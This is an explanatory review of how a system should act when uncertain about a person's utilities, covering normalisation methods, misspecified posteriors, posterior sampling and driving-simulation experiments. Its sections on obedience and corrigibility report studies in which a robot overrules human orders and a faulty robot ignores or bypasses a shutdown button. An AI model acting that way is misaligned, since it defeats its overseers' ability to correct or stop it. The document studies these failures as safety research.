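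The four dishes don't meet the condition. A is the best dish under hypothesis 1 and one of the worst under hypothesis 2, and the travel agent's coast-lover and mountain-lover disagree in the same way. Even sharing the same best and worst outcomes wouldn't settle whether utilities can be averaged, since one type might care less than another about every outcome, including those two.

Two scaling conventions can also describe one person's preferences equally well but rank options differently when utilities are averaged across hypotheses. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* scores an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. In some calculations the weights add up to 1, and in others their squares do. Both conventions describe the same preferences when only one person's weights are being estimated. Suppose, though, that someone is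 equally likely to care only about the first of two features or about both equally. The mean weights are 0.75 and 0.25 under the first convention, and 0.85 and 0.35 under the second. One unit of the first feature therefore scores higher than 2.7 units of the second under the first convention (0.75 to 0.68) but lower under the second convention (0.85 to 0.95).

### Choosing a common unit

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone unsure which moral theory is correct should act. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare methods that rescale every utility function until some statistic, such as the range, is the same for all of them. The table shows the results of applying six such methods to the host's problem, counting the four dishes equally. Each score is the hypothesis's probability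 divided by the statistic for its utility function.

| Statistic made equal | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Score of A | Score of B | Host serves A if hypothesis 1 is more probable than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Best minus mean | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus worst | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.46 |
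| Average gap between two random dishes | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

Two methods lead the host to B and four to A. Each method makes a different assumption about what should count equally. Equalising the range assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally under every hypothesis. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* explains that an agent who knew nothing about its own utility function would choose at random, and that equalising the gap between best and mean makes this agent's gain from learning the function the same under every hypothesis.

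Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by whether equally probable theories get an "equal say" in decisions. They reject both methods that compare the mean with one extreme, because these treat a hypothesis and its reverse differently. Under hypothesis 1, one dish is much better than the rest, and the gap between best and mean is 0.75. If that dish were much worse than the rest instead, the gap would be 0.25, so the reversed hypothesis would get three times the weight.

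They object that the range ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who has a 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the first as condemning ten billion people to agony is under the second, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

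Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer the standard deviation, and give a geometric argument for it. A theory that ranks all options equally has no influence on a decision, so the distance between a utility function and the nearest constant function is a natural measure of influence. With ordinary straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation. Other definitions of distance lead instead to the range or to the average distance from the median.

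Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, is less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that they found no method that was clearly better than the others in every way, and that the crude range method has the best formal properties. For instance, it is the only method in his comparison that is unaffected by duplicate options. Duplicates can change the standard deviation. B and C have the same utility under both hypotheses, so they could be the same stew in two bowls, but if the host removes C from the list, the two hypotheses have the same standard deviation, and B beats A by 1.10 to 1.02.

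A defender of the standard deviation can reply that the host shouldn't count dishes equally. If B and C share the weight of one dish, B wins with or without C. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by the decision maker's prior probability of facing them. The unit then depends on another prior, which has nothing to do with what the guest wants.

Normalising by the range can let an option no one would choose change the decision. Suppose the host could also serve a dish E, worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2. No one would choose E, but it doubles the range under hypothesis 2, so B's advantage over D falls from 0.52 to 0.26 and the host serves A. Armstrong notes that every reasonable normalisation has this weakness, which also affects minimax regret.

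A decision maker can reduce the problem by normalising once across all the choices they might face, instead of separately for each choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these the broad and narrow approaches. When there are only two options, applying any of the six methods narrowly makes the utility gap between them equally large under every hypothesis, so the decision becomes a vote weighted by probability. For example, under three equally likely hypotheses, the rankings of three dishes might be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Choosing between two dishes at a time, the host would then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two votes to one.

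The narrow approach also leaves out how much is at stake. The guest in the earlier example probably enjoys an unusual dish (+1) but might loathe it (−10). Narrow normalisation would make the −10 count no more than the +1, so the host would serve the unusual dish instead of the plain one. The broad approach can preserve the difference, but the host must know roughly where these dishes fall among everything the guest might be offered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the broad approach is hard to use in practice, and present it as an account of which choice is correct, not as a procedure.

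### Using something that every type values

Another way to set the unit is to find something that matters equally under every hypothesis. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests making a dollar worth the same to every candidate. If a coast-lover would pay 500 dollars to go to the coast instead of the mountains, and a mountain-lover would pay 100 for the reverse, the travel agent should book the coast whenever the probability of a coast-lover is above 1/6. However, a candidate who cares little about money would pay almost any amount and so would dominate the average. The commenter suggests replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the person owns, and considers the idea better suited to learning one person's values than to comparing moral theories.

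Utilities seem easier to compare across hypotheses about a person's preferences than across moral theories. Two hypotheses about a guest's taste in fish usually agree about her money, health and free time, which gives a natural basis for comparison. Moral theories may share very little, and the choice of common ground can decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. If the two agree about worlds with one person, the total view dominates almost every real decision that affects population size, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates.

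Even with a common unit, a very improbable hypothesis can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) formally defines this problem and proposes two alternatives to the mean. One discards the most extreme values before averaging, and the other chooses the option with the highest median. Both can discard the hypotheses that matter most. If a guest has a 4% chance of being allergic to a dish (−100) and otherwise enjoys it (+1), the dish's mean utility is −3.04, but an average that drops the top and bottom 5% is +1.

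The median also requires more comparability than the mean, because the hypotheses must share a zero as well as a unit. Suppose three equally likely hypotheses assign two dishes utilities of 0 and 0, 2 and 1, and 2 and 3. The median utilities are 2 and 1, so the host serves the first dish. Adding 10 to both utilities under the first hypothesis changes the medians to 2 and 3, so the host serves the second dish instead. The same shift raises both means equally and doesn't change their ranking.

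### Acting on the mode instead

Some philosophers think there is no correct unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite several who hold that moral theories can never be compared, and John Broome, who thinks they almost never can. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, accept that some theories may be incomparable. Following MacAskill, they suggest averaging the theories that share a scale into a single theory, then using some other method to decide between it and the rest.

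One advantage of choosing by the posterior mode is that it needs no common unit, because rescaling the utilities doesn't change which option is best for the most probable candidate. The earlier finding that a host loses 3.4 by acting on the mode and serving the unusual dish assumed that −10 for one type of guest and +1 for another were on the same scale, so someone who denies this can't claim that loss.

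But the mode depends on how the decision maker divides up the hypotheses. In the four-dish example, hypothesis 2 is the mode, so the host serves B or C. Now suppose the host distinguishes guests who like B very slightly more than C from guests who like C very slightly more than B:

| | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2a | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
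| Hypothesis 2b | 0.26 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The mode is now hypothesis 1, so the host serves A, although the host's beliefs about the guest have barely changed. With a common range, the mean utility of B is still 0.52. Choosing the dish most likely to be the guest's favourite doesn't help here, because A is the favourite with probability 0.48 and B and C with 0.26 each.

Using the mode avoids choosing an arbitrary unit of utility, but with a continuous parameter, the mode depends on an arbitrary choice of how to express that parameter. In the earlier example of a caterer, each unit of a dish is worth exp(t) to the client, where t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable t is 0, which makes a unit worth 1, while the probability density of the value peaks at exp(−1), or about 0.37. A caterer who uses the mode of t prepares 1 unit and has an expected payoff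 of 1.15 under the full posterior. One who uses the mode of the value prepares 0.37 units and expects 0.54, and one who uses the posterior mean of the value prepares 1.65 units and expects 1.36.

### What choices can reveal

Even within one hypothesis, the evidence sometimes doesn't determine the relative sizes of utilities. Benavoli and colleagues note that error-free choices between pairs of acts determine a utility function only up to an increasing transformation. In one of their examples, a learner's posterior mean after 30 such choices gives the right preferences but not the right utilities. If a client only ranks the coast above the lake and the lake above the mountains, the lake could have a utility of 0.8 or 0.1. The numbers used in any average would therefore come mostly from the prior.

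Choices between lotteries show the relative sizes of the utility gaps within each hypothesis. Noisy choices seem to also provide a common unit for comparing gaps across hypotheses. If the precision b is the same for every type, an agent picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their utilities differ by 1/b. With b = 1, a type who picks her favourite 73% of the time has a gap of 1, and a type who does so 95% of the time has a gap of 2.94.

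This unit comes from the assumption about b, since choices reveal only the product of b and the utility gap. The more consistent type might care more about the choice or might just pay more attention, and her weight in the average depends on which explanation is right. A decision maker who uses the noisy-choice model with a fixed b has already assumed a scale, perhaps without noticing. More choices of the same kind could not support that assumption, but other evidence could, such as how much time or money the agent would give up.

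### Agents with more than one utility function

Under each hypothesis so far, the other agent has a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person with several conflicting utility functions. In one example, one act scores 9.47 on the first utility and 3.05 on the second, while another scores 9.10 and 8.88. Neither act is better on both, so a person without fixed weights for the two utilities can't rank the acts. If she is allowed to keep both, a learner can infer both utility functions from her choices, again up to an increasing transformation.

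A forced choice hides the conflict. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who has to choose gives the first utility a weight w and the second 1 − w, and that w varies randomly from one choice to the next around an average of t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on each utility. When the variation is small, the probability that she picks x is approximately

F([t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)),

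where F is the standard normal distribution function and τ is the standard deviation of w.

Suppose a client wants both rest and adventure, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.11. The coast beats the mountains by 1 on rest and loses by 0.8 on adventure, so its average advantage is 0.1, and she picks it about 69% of the time. A second resort beats the mountains by 0.15 on rest and 0.05 on adventure, so its average advantage is also 0.1, but she picks it every time. The difference arises because she is torn over the first choice. A travel agent who assumes the same noise in every choice would wrongly conclude that she cares much more about the second.

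The client's inconsistency therefore looks like error, although she has made no mistakes about either utility. Benavoli and colleagues show that this affects deference, because a robot certain of its estimate never defers to someone who seems fallible. They criticise the usual way of training language models on human preferences for the same reason, since it makes people pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them.

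Their solution is to let people say that two options are incomparable and to give the robot a separate payoff for each utility. One option then beats another only if it dominates it, for example by being better on every utility. If the human never errs, no other option dominates deferring to her. For an uncertain robot, this is weaker than the result for a single utility, where deferring was always optimal, because an undominated option isn't necessarily the right choice. If the human sometimes errs, deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain of her utilities, but only in some cases when it is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues accept that when no option dominates, the robot remains undecided and takes no action.

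People can also decline to choose because they can't tell two options apart, which calls for a different response. A small but noticeable bonus would settle the client's choice between two nearly identical hotels, but it might leave her just as torn between the coast and the mountains. If the agent has to book something anyway, it could estimate her average weight t from many forced choices and treat the weighted sum as her utility function. That would give a complete ranking and a mean to maximise, but the ranking would reflect how she resolves the conflict on average, which she might not accept as a reason to book the coast this time.

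## Whether the posterior can be trusted and computed

A posterior is only as good as the hypotheses and the model of choice behind it. Suppose the travel agent again considers only two types of client, the coast-lover and the mountain-lover, with precision b = 1 and even prior odds. The actual client is neither. She mildly prefers the coast to the mountains and picks it 60% of the time. After 100 choices, the agent has seen 60 for the coast and 40 for the mountains. Each choice of the coast multiplies the odds of a coast-lover by e and each choice of the mountains divides them by e, so the odds are now

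e⁶⁰/e⁴⁰ = e²⁰,

or about 500 million to one. But a client who picks the coast 60% of the time has a utility gap of only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the agent is almost certain that the gap is 1. The posterior's standard deviation is below 0.0001, while its error is 0.59.

If her utilities for the coast and the mountains average 0.5, as they do for both types, they are about 0.70 and 0.30. The lake, at 0.80, is then her best holiday. The agent books the coast, expecting it to give her a utility of 1.00, but she gets 0.70. The mean, the mode and the full posterior all lead to this booking. Penalising spread makes no difference because the posterior has almost no spread left, and the agent sees no value in asking. Minimax regret over the two types would still pick the lake, but only because it does not use any of the 100 choices.

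This problem is called misspecification. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that a misspecified posterior concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the data, here the coast-lover. A wrong prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally don't correct a wrong model. The posterior's intervals also become unreliable, because they keep shrinking at a rate that is right only when the model is right.

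The agent could also be wrong about b. A client with a gap of 1 and a precision of 0.41 would make the same choices as this one. When an expert is more or less random than the learner assumes, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the expert's rewards as rescaled. The paper's bound on the expert's resulting shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% mismatch as for a 10% mismatch.

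### Obedience under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides in each round whether to carry out the action a person orders. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights, and her orders are noisy. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and takes the action that is best under that estimate. If its model is right, a robot that uses the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if she sometimes errs. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

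Milli and colleagues then give the robot a wrong value of b. A robot that uses maximum likelihood still takes the same actions, because halving b just doubles every estimated weight. A robot that uses the posterior mean may act differently, because b determines how far the orders shift its estimate from the prior. In the earlier example, where the prior probability of a coast-lover is 0.2, a single choice of the coast raises that probability to 0.40 if the travel agent assumes b = 1, but to 0.83 if the agent assumes b = 3. The agent books the lake in the first case and the coast in the second.

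Maximum likelihood has this protection only if the value of every action scales with the unknown weights, and the lake's known utility of 0.8 doesn't. After seeing the coast chosen 60 times out of 100, an agent that assumes b = 1 estimates a gap of 0.41 and books the lake, while one that assumes b = 0.4 estimates a gap of about 1 and books the coast. Even when an agent would take the same action under every assumption, that action may still be wrong.

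Errors about what the person cares about had a larger effect. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave maximum-likelihood robots either too many features or too few. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed too often, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When features were missing, the robots obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. If a person gives an order for a reason the robot can't represent, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules it.

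This suggests a test for missing features. Suppose three dishes differ only in spiciness, and the robot assumes that a guest's enjoyment either rises or falls steadily with spice. No set of weights then makes the medium dish the best choice. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best. Their robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and calculates the fraction it would have followed if each had been the first. If this fraction is well below 1, it obeys from then on. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

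Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors elsewhere in the program can defeat such safeguards. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey's subject is corrigibility, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes as cooperating with corrective interventions by a system's creators.

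In Carey's game, a risky route is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe route is worth 1. The person knows which value is right. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the robot treat the −50 as +54. It then expects at least 2 from the risky route, so it takes that route whatever the person orders. The robot therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 on average. The other 95% of games contribute at most 1.45, so the expected total is −1.05 at best.

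Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky route. The faulty robot ignores the button because it expects to gain by continuing. If programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can always order the safe route and press the button if the robot strays. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a way round the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the expected total is negative again.

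Rewarding the robot for stopping doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the reward is large, a working robot also stops and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by continuing, a faulty robot accepts shutdown or avoids the button, depending on which brings slightly more reward.

The off-switch results don't apply here because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. Carey chose the payoffs to make this point, so the game doesn't show how often such errors would occur. He also describes a robot that would pass the ten-order check and still fail. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action and predicts the person's orders perfectly. After the check, it always performs the bad one. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify, which would work even if the rest of the system were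 faulty.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers the precision b together with the person's preferences. If the best-fitting b is low under every hypothesis, the person's behaviour looks random under the robot's model, which suggests that she wants something the model leaves out. The robot can then ask her what she meant or disregard the evidence.

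Twelve people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, each with nine possible values of b. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high b from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, it spread its belief over all the weights and gave the most probability to the lowest values of b.

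The method failed when a missing feature was correlated with one the robot knew about. When the person was in a different position, some paths that kept the cup away from them also kept it away from the laptop. The robot confidently concluded from these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

A second version learns from people pushing the arm while it moves. The robot compares each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A harder push suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot then calculates the probability that any of its hypotheses explains the push. The lower this probability, the less it updates, and at zero it doesn't update at all.

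Bobu and colleagues tested this version on 12 new participants, who corrected either the cup's height or its angle. When the robot's model included the relevant feature, the new method and ordinary learning produced similar regret (p = 0.9991). When the model lacked that feature, the new method produced significantly less regret (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. In such cases, the method stops the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't identify what the person wants. The study covered only simple movements with a few features.

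Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell whether the hypotheses or the model of noisy choice is wrong. If the travel agent could infer b, it would conclude, at odds of about 3,300 to one, that the client was a coast-lover with a precision of 0.41. It would notice that she was less consistent than expected but would still book a trip to the coast.

### Repairing the update

A simple calibration check would have revealed the misfit in the two-type model. A coast-lover with b = 1 should pick the coast about 73 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the observed 60 is three standard deviations too low. The 100 choices are seven times more probable if the client tossed a coin each time than if the client is a coast-lover. The odds of 500 million to one compare the coast-lover only with the mountain-lover, who fits far worse.

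The agent could change its model in several ways:

| Change | Belief after 60 choices of the coast in 100 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coast-lover, almost certain | Book the coast |
| Allow any gap | Gap of 0.39, standard deviation 0.20 | Book the lake |
| Add "none of these" | None of these 0.60, coast-lover 0.40 | Find out more |
| Temper with w = 0.1 | Coast-lover 0.88 | Book the coast |
| Temper with w = 0.05 | Coast-lover 0.73 | Book the lake |

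The second row replaces the two types with a normal prior over the gap, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior leads to the right booking because the true gap is now among the hypotheses. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, including too much also worked better than including too little. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a large enough set of hypotheses can explain almost any single piece of evidence. The decision maker can then detect the misfit only after seeing varied behaviour.

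The third row gives a probability of 0.1 to "none of these", the possibility that neither type is right and the client's chance of picking the coast could be anything from 0 to 1. If the proportions stayed the same over 1,000 choices, the probability of "none of these" would be almost 1. But this hypothesis doesn't specify what the client values, so the agent can use it only as a warning and not to score a holiday.

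Tempering raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power w. With w below 1, each choice counts for less and the posterior stays wider. In the example, the odds become e²⁰ʷ, so w = 0.1 makes 100 choices count as much as two choices in the original table. Tempering delays the false certainty but doesn't prevent it. With w = 0.05, the agent books the lake after 100 choices, but after 1,000 choices, 600 of them for the coast, the odds are about 22,000 to one and it books the coast.

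*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists several of the many ways to set w, including calibrating the posterior against repeated samples and choosing the w that predicts best. Jewson notes that one value of w can't generally correct the spread of every parameter at once. A lower w isn't always better. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart and Yorke-Smith (2025) studied programs that learn the values of actions with a neural network and keep a posterior over those values. Sharpening the posterior improved performance, contrary to theory. They also found that the usual assumption of normal noise was often false, and they recommend working on better priors and noise models.

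### What approximations keep

Even a well-specified posterior can require too much computation to calculate exactly. Bobu and colleagues would have had to sum over every path a person might have taken and every hypothesis. They approximated these sums with 1,500 sample paths and a grid of hypotheses that allowed three values for each weight. Such a grid has at most 27 combinations for three features but up to 59,049 for ten. In the model that Bajgar and colleagues use, even the probability of the expert's choices has no exact formula.

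Approximations differ most when the posterior has more than one peak. Suppose a buyer values an item at about 1 with probability 0.6 and about 3 with probability 0.4. A seller who uses the full posterior charges 3 and earns 1.2 on average.

| Method | What it keeps of the two peaks | Price | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | The higher peak only | 1 | 1.0 |
| Linear-Gaussian updating | One broad bell curve centred between them | 1.5 | 0.6 |
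| Particles | Both, if there are enough particles | Usually 3 | Up to 1.2 |
| Ensemble | Possibly both, in unreliable proportions | 1 or 3 | 1.0 or 1.2 |
| Learned sampler | Both, if its design and training allow it | 1 or 3 | 1.0 or 1.2 |

The broad bell curve has the correct mean (1.8) and standard deviation (0.98), but leads to the lowest income because it assigns high probability to values near 1.8. An assistant with a passive client and a linear payoff could use the same curve without loss, because only the mean matters in that case.

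Particles are sampled utility functions, each with a weight. With ten independent draws from the posterior, there is a 38% chance that at most three have the higher value, in which case the seller charges 1. With 100 draws, the chance that the seller charges 1 falls to 9%. Particle methods that repeatedly resample their draws can also lose a peak. An ensemble may find both peaks, but how many members reach each one depends on the training procedure as well as the posterior probabilities.

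A learned sampler is a neural network trained on simulated agents to turn observed behaviour into draws from a posterior. Training takes a lot of computation, but computing each new posterior then takes little. The network can represent a posterior with two peaks only if its output isn't restricted to a single bell curve, and its draws may be wrong for an agent unlike those in the simulations.

*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) uses linear-Gaussian updating to learn an opponent's objectives during a game. In a differential game, players continuously steer a shared system, such as a machine that a person and a robot control together. A player who acts optimally must satisfy certain equations, which Bianchin and colleagues write so that the unknown weights in the player's objective enter linearly. With a normal prior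 and normal errors, the posterior is also normal, and updating it requires only the latest observation.

In one dimension, if the current estimate has mean m and standard deviation s, and a reading y has an error with standard deviation h, the new mean is

m + (y − m) s²/(s² + h²).

The new spread doesn't depend on the reading, as with the client's ratings of the coast. With m = 0 and s = h = 1, a reading of 1 moves the mean to 0.5 and a reading of 10 moves it to 5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.71 in both cases. A reading of 10 should make the decision maker suspicious, because it is seven standard deviations from the model's prediction. Bianchin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may increase when new behaviour is inconsistent with the estimate, but the spread in their multidimensional formula doesn't depend on the observed behaviour either, and it can't increase.

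In one simulation, they learned a player's objectives from 30 observations, drew 10,000 possible objectives from the posterior and calculated a range for the system's future path. With 99% confidence, the path under another draw from the posterior had at most a 5.31% chance of leaving this range. This guarantee applies only to objectives drawn from the posterior, not to the real opponent. The simulation also did not test a wrong model, because the simulated player was optimal and its objectives came from the same distribution that the learner had used to build its prior.

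### Acting on one random draw

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is a compromise between a point estimate and the full posterior. The decision maker draws one utility function at random from the posterior, takes the best option for it, observes the result, updates the posterior and draws again. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) describes this as choosing each action with the probability that it is optimal. The method dates from 1933. Each decision requires planning for only one utility function, but the spread of the posterior still influences what the decision maker tries.

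After seeing the client choose the coast once, the travel agent assigns a probability of 0.73 to the client being a coast-lover. With posterior sampling, it books the coast 73% of the time and the mountains otherwise. The expected utility is 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, compared with 0.73 for acting on the mode and 0.80 for booking the lake. Posterior sampling never books the lake because the lake is not the best option for either type. For a single choice, posterior sampling can therefore do worse than even a crude point estimate.

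Suppose the client takes ten holidays, and a trip to the coast or the mountains reveals her type while a trip to the lake doesn't. An agent that always maximises the current mean books the lake every time, learns nothing and gets a total of 8.0. Posterior sampling gets 0.61 on the first trip and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9.61. An agent that plans all ten trips with the full posterior tries the coast first and gets 9.73, only slightly more than posterior sampling.

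Russo and Van Roy prove that with K possible actions, posterior sampling's total expected shortfall over T choices grows no faster than √(KT log T), so the average shortfall per choice approaches zero. They compare it with methods that score each action by its highest plausible value, which rewards uncertainty rather than penalising it. Both lead the decision maker to try options it knows little about.

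They also limit the harm from a wrong prior. Suppose the correct prior probability of a coast-lover is 0.5 but the agent uses 0.1. The expected shortfall is then at most five times what it would be if 0.1 were correct, because five is the largest ratio of correct to assumed probability. If the agent had assumed a probability of 0, there would be no limit. The result doesn't apply when the agent has a wrong model of how the evidence arises. Posterior sampling is also unsuitable when an early mistake could be disastrous, as with a dish that might trigger a serious allergy.

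### When plentiful data settle the matter

With enough data, the choice between a point estimate and the full posterior often stops mattering. Jewson describes the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior for a correctly specified model approaches a normal distribution centred on the true parameter, given some regularity conditions. With n independent observations, its spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The mean, the mode and the maximum-likelihood estimate then converge. For a smooth payoff, the payoff lost by replacing the posterior with a point estimate is proportional to the fourth power of the spread, so ten times as much data makes the loss about 100 times smaller.

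The posterior is also only useful if the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies actions that are optimal under more than one goal. Suppose one type of guest eats only fish, while another likes fish and meat equally and picks between them at random. If the types are equally likely, seeing the guest order fish raises the probability of the first type to only 2/3, even if neither type makes mistakes. More orders from the same menu would eventually show which type the guest is, but orders at a restaurant that serves only fish never would.

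Payoffs with a sharp threshold, as in the ultimatum, remain an exception even when the model is right and the evidence is informative. More data reduce the margin the decision maker needs to add to the estimate, but they do not reduce the loss from leaving it out.

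## Experiments that compare one estimate with the whole posterior

In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,500 encounters at an intersection to compare ways of acting on beliefs about another driver. A robot car has to cross, and an oncoming car either drives straight on or turns left across its path, with equal probability. The robot car observes only the other car's position and orientation over the last 15 time steps.

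Each car's penalty rises with its distance from its goal and with how hard it steers and accelerates, and rises steeply when the cars get too close. At every step, the robot car estimates the other driver's goal and works out a pair of paths in which neither car could lower its penalty by changing only its own path. The plan therefore allows for the other driver's reaction. The robot car then drives the first part of its path, observes the other car again and repeats the calculation.

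Jain and colleagues sample from the posterior with a neural network, which they trained on 560 simulated encounters not labeled with the drivers' goals. The network outputs a possible goal based on a car's movements, and a game solver calculates how both cars would drive if that goal were correct. Training adjusts the network until the calculated paths match the recorded ones. The network also learns a prior, the distribution of goals among drivers in general. Once trained, it draws 1,000 possible goals from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds.

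Jain and colleagues compared five planners:

- The full-posterior planner sorts the 1,000 goals into two groups and minimises the average cost over both.
- The mode planner takes the most probable goal from the same posterior and treats it as certain.
- Maximum likelihood with a random start ignores the prior. It picks a goal at random and adjusts it step by step to make the observed movements more probable.
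- Maximum likelihood with a prior start does the same, but begins from a goal drawn from the learned prior.
- The prior-only planner draws a goal from the learned prior and ignores how the other car moves.

The table gives the collision rates in encounters where the other car turned left.

| Planner | Other car reaches the intersection first | Robot car reaches it first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
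| Mode | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, prior start | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Prior only | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Most of the improvement over maximum likelihood comes from combining the learned prior with inference, which the mode planner already does. When the other car arrives first, switching from randomly started maximum likelihood to the mode lowers the collision rate by 16.3 percentage points, and keeping the whole posterior lowers it by another 0.8. When the robot car arrives first, the reductions are 5.4 and 1.4 points.

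Neither the prior nor inference achieves much alone. Before the other car reaches the intersection, many goals explain its movements equally well, so maximum likelihood may settle on almost any of them. Using the prior only to start the search barely helps, because it doesn't change which goal the search favours. A simpler simulation by Jain and colleagues shows why the evidence can be so weak. A car stuck behind a slower one on a single-lane road drives at the slower car's speed, however much faster its driver would like to go. The learned sampler returned a wide posterior with two peaks, close to its prior, for the stuck car, and a narrow posterior around the correct speed when the road ahead was clear.

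The advantage of the full posterior over the mode is less certain than the percentages suggest. The rates in the first column match a group of 129 encounters, in which the mode planner had one collision and the full-posterior planner had none. Those in the second column match 580 encounters, in which the mode planner had 13 collisions and the full-posterior planner had 5. If the encounters were independent for the two planners, a difference of eight would be slightly less than two standard errors. Jain and colleagues also defined collisions strictly, counting any encounter in which the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot car knew the other driver's goal.

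When the robot car arrived first, the full-posterior planner was both safer and more efficient than the mode planner. The mode planner sometimes committed too early in these encounters, so both cars entered the intersection and then had to brake. When the other car arrived first, the full-posterior planner's extra caution slightly raised the robot car's cost. When the other car drove straight on, the mode planner was the most efficient because caution was unnecessary.

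If the inferred counts are right, and neither planner had a collision when the other car drove straight, keeping the whole posterior prevented nine collisions in 1,500 encounters, or about one in every 167. Keeping it would be worthwhile for anyone who considers a collision more than 167 times as bad as the average delay it adds per encounter. Most passengers would accept a few seconds' delay for that reduction in risk.

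The simulated drivers' goals came from the same distribution as the training data, so the tests don't show how well either planner would work with a wrong prior. The comparison with maximum likelihood changes the method of calculation as well as the prior. The comparison between the mode and the full posterior is cleaner because both planners use the same sampler. No planner used the posterior mean, which would have been a poor estimate here because averaging a goal to the left with a goal straight ahead gives a place where neither kind of driver is going.

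Better evidence can improve results about as much as keeping the full posterior. In a more realistic simulator, Jain and colleagues gave the sampler a photograph of the other vehicle as well as its movements. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. Adding the photograph cut the collision rate from 1.57% to zero when a left-turning car arrived first. In another test, the photograph distinguished trucks, which always went straight, from cars, which could do either. Collisions with left-turning cars fell from 1.73% to 0.58%, although these rates match counts of just three and one in 173 encounters. The robot car also steered less when the photograph showed a truck, because it no longer had to prepare for a left turn.

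### Planning for what the next few seconds will reveal

Besides averaging over the two groups of goals, the full-posterior planner in these tests uses contingency planning. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* for encounters where the other agent's intention will soon become clear. The decision maker plans a single course of action up to a chosen moment, called the branching time, and then a separate continuation for each possible intention.

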